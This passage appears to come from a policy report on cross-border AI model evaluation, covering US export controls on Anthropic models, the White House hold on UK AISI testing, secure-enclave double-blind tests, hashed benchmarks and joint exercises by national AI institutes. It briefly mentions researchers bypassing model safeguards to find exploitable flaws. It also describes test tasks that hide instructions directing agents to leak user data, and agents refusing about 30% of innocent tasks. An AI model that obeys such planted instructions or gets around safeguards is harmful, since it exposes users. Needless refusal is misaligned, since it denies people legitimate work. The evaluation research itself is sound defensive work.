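*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign staff in the United States, could use either model. According to press reports, an American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards, which would let users make the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it couldn't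 block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

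Mayer Brown considers two parts of the letter new. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to cancel the order, partly on those grounds.

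The claim that using a model is itself an export is broader than the one in Just Security's article, which concerns answers that contain controlled information. If it is correct, Commerce could require a licence for every foreign test of an American model over the internet, including tests on harmless subjects.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Four days later Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

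In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without a comparable order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the administration had requested the limit and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The informal request and the legal order therefore had similar effects on foreign customers, but those customers could challenge only the order in court.

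The United States had reasonable security concerns. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and a person in China can use an American model without stealing its weights. But the June order covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. It cut off access for the allied governments that the United States relies on to defend shared software, and for foreign employees who might have helped Anthropic repair the safeguards. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own AI.

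### The September hold on British testing

UK AISI met a similar obstacle three months later. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy, and that a British official confirmed the report. Anthropic appeared to have complied already, since it had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

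Officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official gave Politico another reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House had published no such policy, so the companies and the British could not look up how long a review would take or what would count as passing it.

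Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. Anyone, including a criminal, could buy access to models already on sale. The institute stood to lose time with models before their release and access to versions without safeguards, both of which it needs to find a problem while the developer can still fix it.

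The case for an American review first is strongest for a model like Mythos. If it can find flaws in American government systems, every extra organisation that has it before those flaws are fixed adds some risk of a leak. But one vetted institute in an allied country adds little risk compared with the dozens of companies that had early access to Mythos Preview. Delay also has a drawback for Americans, because British testers have found weaknesses in American models that the developers then fixed. The American and British governments could have tested the models at the same time.

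The White House reversed its decision 17 days after Politico's report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that developers may again give the institute early access. The article cites the Telegraph, which first reported the reversal on 11 October. The article gives no reason for the change. The interruption probably lasted longer than 17 days, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the request became public.

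The British government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). By 1 December the institute had published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so cooperation with OpenAI had recovered quickly.

### What an agreement could remove

An allied government that wants better access has to deal with barriers of very different kinds.

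| Barrier | Where it comes from | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for most biological technology outside the Australia Group | BIS regulation | Joining the group, a multi-year licence or a new exception |
| Licences for technology to produce ricin and saxitoxin | BIS regulation, reflecting a treaty | A multi-year licence |
| Authorisation for information on military biological agents | State Department regulation | A multi-year authorisation or a new exemption |
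| The secret cyber benchmark | Executive order and classification | An agreement to share classified information |
| A licence requirement for a particular model | A letter from the Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, or perhaps a court |
| A request to withhold models | White House officials | The same officials |

The United States has relaxed its export rules to support an international agreement before. BIS (2024) dropped some licence requirements for Britain and Australia to support AUKUS, their defence partnership with the United States. It noted that both countries had strong export controls and belonged to all four of the main international export control groups. Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland also belong to all four, so they could make a similar case for sharing AI test material.

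BIS can make such a change quickly. The 2023 rule for Australia Group members took effect on the day of publication, and BIS didn't have to invite public comments first. The AUKUS rule, though, came more than two years after the three governments announced their partnership. In both cases BIS had to decide that a group of countries was trustworthy, which is easier when their export controls resemble the American ones. The UAE and Singapore would have to give BIS more evidence that they can be trusted.

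Even without a new rule, a foreign institute can ask its American contractor to apply for multi-year authorisations before testing starts. These name the people or organisations that may receive the material and cover repeated transfers. The EU could require such applications in its contracts. All EU countries are in the Australia Group, so little of the biological material needs a licence, but contractors may still need State Department authorisation for anything related to military use. Hiring someone new at the institute would require another application, and its foreign-born staff might need separate treatment under the ITAR.

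None of this would have protected UK AISI in September. It had years of experience, a close intelligence relationship with the United States and companies willing to share their models, but it lost access because a White House office asked. A government could ask the United States to promise advance notice, a time limit on American reviews or permission to test alongside the American centre. A later administration could abandon such a promise without changing any regulation, although a written one would at least give the ally grounds to complain.

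Openly released models are the best protection for an institute that might suddenly lose access to closed ones. The White House review doesn't cover them, and an institute that has already downloaded one can keep testing it whatever Washington decides. An institute that relied on open models would learn about new dangers some months late, but it would still have a working cyber range, practised staff and results to compare with when its access to the closed models returned.

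## Testing against secret material without handing it over

Even when the law allows two governments to test a model together, each may be unwilling to hand over its part of the test. Suppose a Korean company has an unreleased model, and a US weapons laboratory has a secret set of questions that would show whether the model is dangerous. If the laboratory sends the questions to Korea, it reveals some of what it knows about weapons, and the company could train its model on them. If the company sends the model's weights to the laboratory, it gives a foreign government a copy of its most valuable product. Both sides also want a result they can trust, although neither will have seen everything that went into it.

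Nuclear disarmament raises much the same problem. Inspectors want to confirm that a country is taking apart a real warhead, but the country can't let them look inside it.

### How Norway inspected a British weapons site

Britain and the United States can study this problem in depth because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified nuclear weapons information (US Department of Energy, 2017). Britain and Norway could not exchange such information when they began working together in 2007, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Norway to receive help with weapon design. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes the work their scientists did despite this restriction. The British scientists came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads, and the Norwegians from energy, defence and radiation-protection laboratories.

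Britain and Norway first practised "managed access", which means planning how to let inspectors into a secret site without revealing its secrets. The exercises used an invented treaty between Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Luvania, which did not. Norway played the host in 2008 and 2009. In December 2010 the two sides swapped roles, and Norwegian inspectors visited a building at the Atomic Weapons Establishment unconnected with real dismantling work.

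The Norwegian inspectors left the 2010 visit unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process. Their hosts had been told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The hosts withheld the building's plans and described its purpose so vaguely that the two sides misunderstood each other. They also wouldn't say how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether someone could bypass the seals. Fire and explosives rules shortened the visit and made it harder for the inspectors to talk to one another.

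Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that both sides should agree on procedures and vocabulary well before a visit. They also recommended asking why each piece of information is secret. A host that reveals how it guards a building can change the arrangements afterwards, but it can't take back a warhead design. AI testers could sort their questions the same way. If a question is secret only to stop developers from training on it, testers can show it to the developer after the test and replace it. They have to keep a question secret permanently if it reveals a step in making a weapon.

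Smaller states can rehearse this without foreign help. Norway and Britain suggest that countries without nuclear weapons ask staff at their own sensitive sites what restrictions inspectors are likely to face. A Swiss AI institute could similarly ask Spiez Laboratory to write a secret chemistry test, then try to get a useful result from the test.

### A device that shows only pass or fail

The second part of the project was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and displays only whether it passes a test.

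Plutonium gives off gamma rays in a pattern that depends on its mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the element). Weapons-grade plutonium has a high ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. A country may want to keep the exact ratio in its warheads secret, so the device calculates the ratio, compares it with a threshold both sides have agreed on, and shows only a pass or a fail. The Norwegians could help design the device without learning anything about a real warhead.

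The team tried the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then modified it to improve its accuracy. In 2014 they tested it again on standard samples with known ratios. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments still called it a research tool. Countries with and without nuclear weapons took part in a later exercise. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports that participants thought such devices, combined with inspection procedures, should make international monitoring possible, although tough challenges remained.

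Both sides have to trust the device. The host fears that it records more than it displays, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass every time. Each side would have good reason to suspect a device the other had built alone, so Britain and Norway designed theirs together from ordinary commercial parts. They wrote two versions of the software, in different kinds of programming language, to find out which was easier to check. After both sides have checked the device, it still needs to be guarded against tampering.

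Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to notice a problem. Switzerland, for example, might trust an American weapons laboratory completely and still be unable to tell whether the laboratory had marked a Swiss model's answers correctly.

A pass-or-fail display can also reveal the secret value if people use it too often. Suppose an inspector knows that a secret ratio lies between 10 and 20 and can choose a new threshold for each measurement. Setting the first threshold at 15 halves the range, and the next measurement halves it again. After ten measurements, the inspector knows the ratio to within about 0.01. A laboratory that judges foreign models should therefore fix the pass mark in advance and limit how many versions a developer can submit.

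### Sending the model to the secret-holder

The simplest method for AI is to take the model to the secret test, much as Anthropic did with the NNSA. Specialists question the model on a closed network, and whoever holds the secrets decides how much of the result the developer may see. American weapons laboratories have since gained more experience of running commercial models on secret networks. In August 2025 the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network. Researchers at Livermore and Sandia can also use it. Los Alamos wanted the model for research, including on the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. It did not say that it would test whether o3 itself was dangerous, but it could use the same arrangement to run such tests.

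In both cases the company and the laboratory were American. A French or Korean company using an American laboratory would have to trust a foreign government not to copy its model or study how it was made. Once the weights are on the laboratory's computers, little apart from a contract prevents this.

The makers of Apertus and Falcon don't have this problem, because anyone can download their models. An American laboratory could test Apertus without asking, and Switzerland would have to negotiate only over how much the laboratory told it.

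Switzerland would still need a way to check the laboratory's work. It could borrow an idea from the plutonium tests and ask the laboratory to judge several models of known ability along with the new one. If the laboratory rated a small model from 2023 as more dangerous than one of the best models of 2026, the Swiss would know something had gone wrong. This would catch large errors but not subtle ones, and the laboratory would have to reveal only a few extra verdicts.

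### Running the model and the test in a sealed computer

If a developer won't hand over its model's weights and a tester won't hand over its questions, they can put both into a secure enclave. This is a sealed area inside a computer, with memory that the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

The two sides also need to know what software the enclave is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the file from its hash. If the signed hash matches the one the two sides expect, they know that nobody has swapped the software.

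Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how a test works:

1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them rents a computer and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side checks the signed hash.
3. If necessary, each provides a fake version of its model or questions, so that the other can write software that will work with the real one.
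4. Each uploads its real material in encrypted form.
5. Each reads the other's code and approves it. Either side can black out secret parts if a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side the two have agreed should get it.

OpenMined, a non-profit group that develops software for this purpose, first tried the idea with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Neither side used secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the material and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest of the time deciding what to run and approving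 it, even though they were all on the same call.

Running a model in an enclave used to be very expensive. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave that had no graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running the model on a graphics processor without an enclave, mostly because the chip was slower. Graphics processors with built-in enclaves now exist, and Trask, Messing and colleagues put the loss of speed at less than 5%.

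Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into their enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full version scored 58.9% outside the enclave. A government that tested a compressed model for dangerous abilities could likewise underestimate the full version on sale.

Their design would also help governments abroad because the enclave publishes the result together with hashes of the model, the test software and the questions. If the company serves customers from an enclave too, anyone can check that they are using the model that was tested. In 2026 two versions of Claude Mythos Preview had the same name but different abilities, and comparing their hashes would have distinguished them.

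### The first tests with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model that it keeps private, with questions that they kept secret from Google. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used prompts from the industry group MLCommons that had never been shown to any model. Their subjects included CBRN weapons, explosives, cyber attacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote its own prompts to find out whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore.

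OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the testers couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses. So an enclave can let a tester's own experts read long answers that the developer never sees.

Singapore tested an American company's private model without showing the company its questions, which is encouraging for smaller states. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), suggests that the method will be particularly important for cyber security tests and tests by governments. NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both the developer and the owner of the data.

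But the testers had to trust Google more than the word "double-blind" suggests. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses:

- Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much work, so the testers could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild it exactly and check that they get the same hash.
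- Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

Google also owned the computers. The usual argument for an enclave is that the computer's owner could cheat only with the chip manufacturer's help. That is less reassuring when the owner has an interest in the test, and Google had made the model and supplied software that nobody else could fully inspect. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but a government with more sensitive questions would do better to rent the computer from another company or use its own.

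None of the prompts was a state secret, either. If someone broke into the enclave, MLCommons and Singapore would have to write new questions, whereas a weapons laboratory might lose information that it could never make secret again. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks that researchers have found on enclaves, and a foreign intelligence service might know of others. They note that two sides that distrust one chip manufacturer can repeat the test on another's chips. Repeating the test makes the result more believable, but it also increases the risk to the secrets, because a flaw in either chip could expose them.

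This kind of testing is also harder with the largest models, which are the ones that the governments most worried about AI want to test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model, and the Google tests used one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 of these processors just to hold it, and more memory to run. OpenMined's account of the 2024 trial warns that the timing of messages between many chips could reveal something about the model.

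### Publishing scrambled answers

A third method needs no special computer and no meeting between the two sides. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes publishing a test's questions in plain language and its answers only as hashes. It would work like this:

1. Several experts write questions and answers, hash the answers and send everything to an organiser. The organiser never sees the answers in plain language.
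2. The organiser sends each expert the others' questions. The experts answer the ones they can and hash those answers too.
3. The organiser drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The organiser publishes the remaining questions and hashes.
5. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers and counts how many match.

Websites check passwords in a similar way, and both methods are vulnerable to repeated guessing. Suppose a question has a million possible answers and each takes one second to hash. One machine could try them all in about 11.6 days, and a thousand machines could do it in about 17 minutes. On average, either setup would find the right answer in half that time.

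The organiser can slow down each guess. Bricman describes a setting at which one processor core can make about one guess a minute. A million guesses would then take one core almost two years, but a thousand cores would still finish in about 17 hours. An honest developer with 500 questions would wait more than eight hours on one core, which is tolerable.

Many useful questions have far fewer than a million plausible answers. If the cheesemaker's test asked for the right cellar temperature to the nearest half-degree, an attacker would need to try only about 60 answers. An attacker can also use a language model to put the most likely answers first. If the right one is among the model's first thousand guesses, a single machine trying one guess a second will find it within 17 minutes.

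Bricman replies that a test of this kind only has to make guessing less attractive than other ways of finding the information. That might be good enough for an obscure fact in chemistry, but not for a nuclear weapon, because the guesser learns from every match that an expert agrees, and a public list of hashes would make that confirmation permanently available to everyone. Showing only the total number of matches wouldn't solve this because, as Bricman points out, someone could change one answer, submit the set again and see whether the total changed.

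The questions are also a risk, since anyone can read them and learn which subjects worry the experts. Bricman considers hiding the sensitive questions among harmless ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while getting all of those wrong.

The method also depends on the developer's honesty. A developer that runs the test in private can report any score, so Bricman recommends the method only for people who want to learn about their own models. He does not report any trial of the method.

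### Choosing between the methods

The best choice depends on which side has more to lose.

| | Model goes to the secret-holder | Sealed computer | Hashed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the secret-holder learns | All the model's answers | The answers or only a score, as the two sides agree | Only what the developer reports |
| What the developer learns | Whatever the secret-holder decides to say | Whatever the two sides agreed | Which answers were right |
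| What could leak | The model's weights | The weights or the questions, through a flaw or uninspected code | The answers, through guessing |
| Use so far | Secret nuclear tests of Claude | Private but unclassified prompts, in 2026 | No reported trial |

Only the first method keeps nuclear weapons secrets inside a building controlled by whoever holds them. A sealed computer is more useful to a country that wants to test a closed American model with private questions it has written itself, as Singapore did. Hashing could help a small developer check its model's knowledge of chemistry before asking for outside help, provided the answers are exact names or formulas that are hard to guess.

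### Judging long answers and explaining failures

The British and Norwegian device works because physicists agree on what a high proportion of plutonium-239 means. Nobody has found a similar measurement for a model's plan to make a nerve agent, so someone who understands nerve agents has to read it. A sealed computer can carry the plan to that person safely, but it is of little use to a country that has no such person.

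The secret-holder could instead put an automatic marker and secret marking guidance into the enclave and release only the score. But automatic markers can give marks that are too high, as in the petunia exercise, so an expert with the right clearance would have to check a sample of the marks, and check again whenever a new model answered in a different style.

A score on its own can also mislead people about what a model knows. The compressed Llama model's score of 51.4% counted answers that the marking software couldn't read as wrong. Excluding them raised the score to 57.4%, which implies that about one answer in ten was unreadable. Schnabl and colleagues could work this out because they ran the whole experiment themselves. A government that received only the first figure would have underestimated the model, which is a more harmful mistake than overestimating it when testing for dangerous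 abilities.

The developer needs reasons as well as a score, but each detail the laboratory gives reveals a little more of the test. As a compromise, they could agree in advance on a short list of reasons, such as "the model refused to answer", "the marker could not read the answers" or "the model gave accurate help with production". Picking one reason from a list of eight reveals no more than answering three yes-or-no questions would. The laboratory's specialists would have to write the list, since only they know which reasons are safe to give.

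## Joint tests by the network of national AI institutes

Governments that can't share secrets can still test AI models together on subjects that don't involve secrets. Nine countries and the EU can do this through the International Network, which their AI institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are not members, although public institutions there release the Apertus and Falcon models, respectively.

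The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" in its mission statement. The network can organise tests and publish advice, but it cannot require companies to provide models or members to share findings. Each institute decides which tests to join.

Around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "Safety" from the network's name. The new name reflects a greater emphasis on the science of measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain became the coordinator for 2026. The American centre remained a member, and NIST said in February that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

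### Fraud and leaked information in nine languages

The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* lists the exercise's subjects as general knowledge, different languages and made-up answers. The second exercise tested conversations in several languages. The third, published in July 2025, was the largest and dealt with AI agents. Every member except the United States took part in it.

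*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led those on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led those on cyber attacks. The institutes withheld the models' names because they mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so a government can't use the results to decide whether a particular model is safe.

For the tests on fraud and leaks, the institutes adapted 156 tasks, mostly from public collections, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone the user's private data. A third group was harmless but easy to get wrong, for example because a list of posts to publish included a password. The agents used simulated tools,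 so they couldn't send real money or emails.

A larger closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open one passed 23%. In the earlier conversation tests, the best results were close to 99%. The models and tasks were different, but the gap suggests a model that refuses to describe a fraud may still help carry one out.

An agent could fail a task by doing harm, but also by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in ways like these last two. The French team therefore recommended reporting each type of task separately. Weapons tests also need to distinguish a model that gave dangerous help from one that gave no useful answer, because the two results call for opposite responses.

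The Canadian team, which marked the Farsi answers, found another reason a score could be misleading. Agents often began a harmful task in both languages but finished it only in English, because the tools failed more often in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

Most differences between languages were too small to interpret. The larger model passed 89 of the 156 tasks in English and 74 in Farsi. If the two sets were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven.

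Two other AI models also marked the agents' work, and they disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language. The models were usually too lenient. One task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the models classed the request as innocent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute that marks answers automatically in its own language needs to check more of them by hand than it would in English.

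### The cyber tests

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests on two open models, Model E and Model F. They used 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from the Cybench collection and 79 mostly easier ones from Intercode. The American centre took no part, but the testers used its published version of Cybench.

Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle. The institutes then changed one setting at a time, such as the instructions, the available tools or the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 68% of its Intercode attempts and 11% of its Cybench attempts, compared with 57% and 8% for Model F. Most changes made little difference. Higher temperatures worsened Model E's results but not Model F's, although the summary of the findings swaps the two models. The practical advice is still to try several temperatures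 on a few puzzles first.

Faults in the tests mattered more. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search of the Intercode records found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Had all those attempts succeeded, Model F's score would have risen from about 57% to 74% and Model E's from about 68% to 72%, putting Model F ahead. Seah and colleagues think the agents could have found ways round the faults, so this is an extreme case, but it shows why testers should read the records before comparing two models.

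Neither model gained much from using more than a million tokens on a puzzle, but Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might make better use of a larger token budget. Nine months later, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on Britain's cyber range.

### Which specialists took part

The institutes mostly contributed engineers, AI researchers and native speakers.

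| Member | Main contributions |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the fraud and leak tests on its Moonshot software; marked Hindi answers |
| Britain | Ran cyber tests; supplied statistical software |
| Australia | Ran cyber tests; checked the English marking |
| EU | Ran cyber tests |
| Canada | Marked Farsi answers; helped analyse the cyber results |
| France | Marked French answers; tried different instructions for the automatic marker |
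| South Korea | Tried models of different sizes; helped analyse the cyber results |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks; helped analyse the cyber results |
| Japan | Checked the English marking |

Australia has published the most about where its experts came from. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names researchers from CSIRO's Data61, the University of New South Wales, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. It does not list the Australian Signals Directorate. These researchers could run hacking puzzles and improve the statistics, but the exercise did not include judging how a hostile state would use the same model.

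None of the three exercises covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the network has not announced a later one that did. Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise by testing how agents handle sensitive data in everyday use. The network will focus next on agents' capabilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

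The closest thing to a joint weapons-related test was in 2024, when two members, the British and American institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 on biology, among other subjects. The two countries already exchanged secret intelligence and had agreements with the developer, neither of which was true of the whole network.

### The guidance Britain promised

In April 2026 Britain promised guidance on testing models, and the network delivered it in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests written by others. It recommends two free software packages for running them, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and explains how to choose a test, get the best performance from a model, keep records and look for faults.

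The advice leaves out writing new tests, interpreting results, red-teaming, expert assessment and uplift studies, which are the parts of a dangerous-capability assessment that depend most on weapons and cyber specialists. A new institute could follow all of it and still not know whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work.

The guidance suggests dividing a test's questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. This helps because testers who adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score may end up measuring how well they tuned the model to the test.

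This advice is hard to follow with a small set of questions written by specialists. The cheese ministry had 40, so it would keep only about ten for the final score. If the model got five of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 19% to 81%. The network treats the percentages in this advice as a rule of thumb. A small institute could use similar public questions to adjust its prompts and save all 40 specialist questions for the final test.

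The members have also not agreed on whether a test should start from a "risk model", which resembles a threat model. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the use of risk models among the questions that earlier discussions left open. A weapons test needs one, though a test of general knowledge may not.

### Agreements between pairs of countries

Smaller agreements go further on sharing staff. Britain and Australia signed one in Canberra on 25 May 2026 that allows for staff exchanges. SecurityWorldMarket's *UK and Australia pact on AI security risks* (2026) reports that the two countries' AI institutes will also share what they learn about AI models, including their use in cyber attacks, do joint research and develop better ways to test models.

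An Australian who spent six months on Britain's cyber team would learn things that nobody writes in a guidance document, such as how to tell that a model has cheated. But to work on secret tests there, they would need a British clearance, or Britain would have to accept their Australian one. The ministers announced nothing about clearances or secret material.

Australia and Canada signed a memorandum on their AI institutes in March. The parties were the two countries' industry departments, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). Neither department runs its country's chemical defence laboratory, so each institute would need a second, domestic agreement before the two could exchange chemists.

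### The Five Eyes statement

The Five Eyes countries have long had secure channels for exchanging secrets. On 22 June 2026, the heads of their cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about AI. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they wrote that they expected models, within months, to exceed what industry was prepared for.

They gave organisations much the same advice as Australia had given in April. The statement contained no test results or methods and did not mention the AI institutes.

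That makes it useful to a company director but almost no help to someone designing a cyber range. The agencies may well have exchanged test results in private. Some also have direct experience of the models. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), for example, said two days later that it was taking part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos. New Zealand signed the Five Eyes statement but doesn't belong to the International Network, so its cyber agency has no national institute in the network through which to share what it learns.

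### What is safe to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers which kinds of AI safety work a country could share even with a rival. It examines whether sharing would speed up dangerous AI, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets or create an opening for sabotage. It concludes that common procedures, and research on ways to check claims about AI systems, are easier to share than tests and the infrastructure for running them.

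Tests can reveal sensitive information. A technique for getting the best performance from a model in a test may also improve the model in ordinary use. A difficult test of a model's weapons knowledge gives anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress. Estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a power grid may require details of the grid's defences.

Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot probably carries little risk of revealing secrets. They also cite a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

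Allies have less reason to fear sabotage, so they can share more than this analysis allows. But a secret can still leak from an ally, and a technique that Britain teaches France could end up helping the French AI company Mistral.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) has suggested rules for anyone who evaluates AI models, from developers to government institutes. It distinguishes between sharing with the public, with trusted bodies and with the model's developer. Testers should tell the public how they built and checked a test, perhaps with some invented examples. They could tell network members and the developer how they got round a model's safeguards. They should share CBRN and hacking questions only with vetted people who need them.

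Under these rules, any member of the network could receive a method for tricking a chatbot into answering weapons questions, but membership alone would not be enough to receive the questions themselves. The ministry does not specify who would do the vetting. A Korean institute might accept South Korea's own security check, while an American laboratory might not.

The various arrangements share very different things.

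| Arrangement | Methods and tools | Findings | People | Secret material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third joint exercise | Tasks, software and marking instructions | Published without the models' names | Joint work on marking and analysis | None |
| July guidance | Advice on automated tests | None | None | None |
| Britain–Australia agreement | Testing practice | Research on models and risks | Exchanges possible | None announced |
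| Five Eyes statement | None | A general warning | None | None in the statement |

### Forty years of sharing chemical defence research

Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already share research on defence against chemical, biological and radiological weapons. According to Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, the defence secretary told an MP that the four countries had "long-standing" arrangements to exchange information on chemical defence and choose new subjects for research.

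AI testers could use the structure of this cooperation. CBR MOU's *Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Defense* (2007), a brochure about the agreement, describes task forces that spent 12 to 24 months on a well-defined problem and working groups that lasted several years. One task force studied how to identify chemical warfare agents. A group with "tripartite" in its name assessed threat agents, which suggests that one of the four countries did not take part in some of the work.

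Today there are four working groups, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Chemical, Biological and Radiological Defence Cooperative Program*. They share information about threats, advise decision-makers and develop ways to protect people and equipment. The current agreement expires in 2027, and the four governments are negotiating a replacement.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used the agreement to test an AI model, although such work could be secret. The Australian description doesn't mention AI, and the negotiations would be a good time to add it. A task force of chemists from the four countries could spend a year writing a common set of questions and marking guidance, which each country could then use to test models from its own developers.

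Civilian institutes would need a way to join, which also has a precedent. One of the four working groups, on drugs, vaccines and diagnostics, includes the countries' health departments as well as their defence departments. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group says that official support for this working group in Australia dates from a national memorandum signed in late 2012. An industry department could sign a similar memorandum on behalf of its AI institute.

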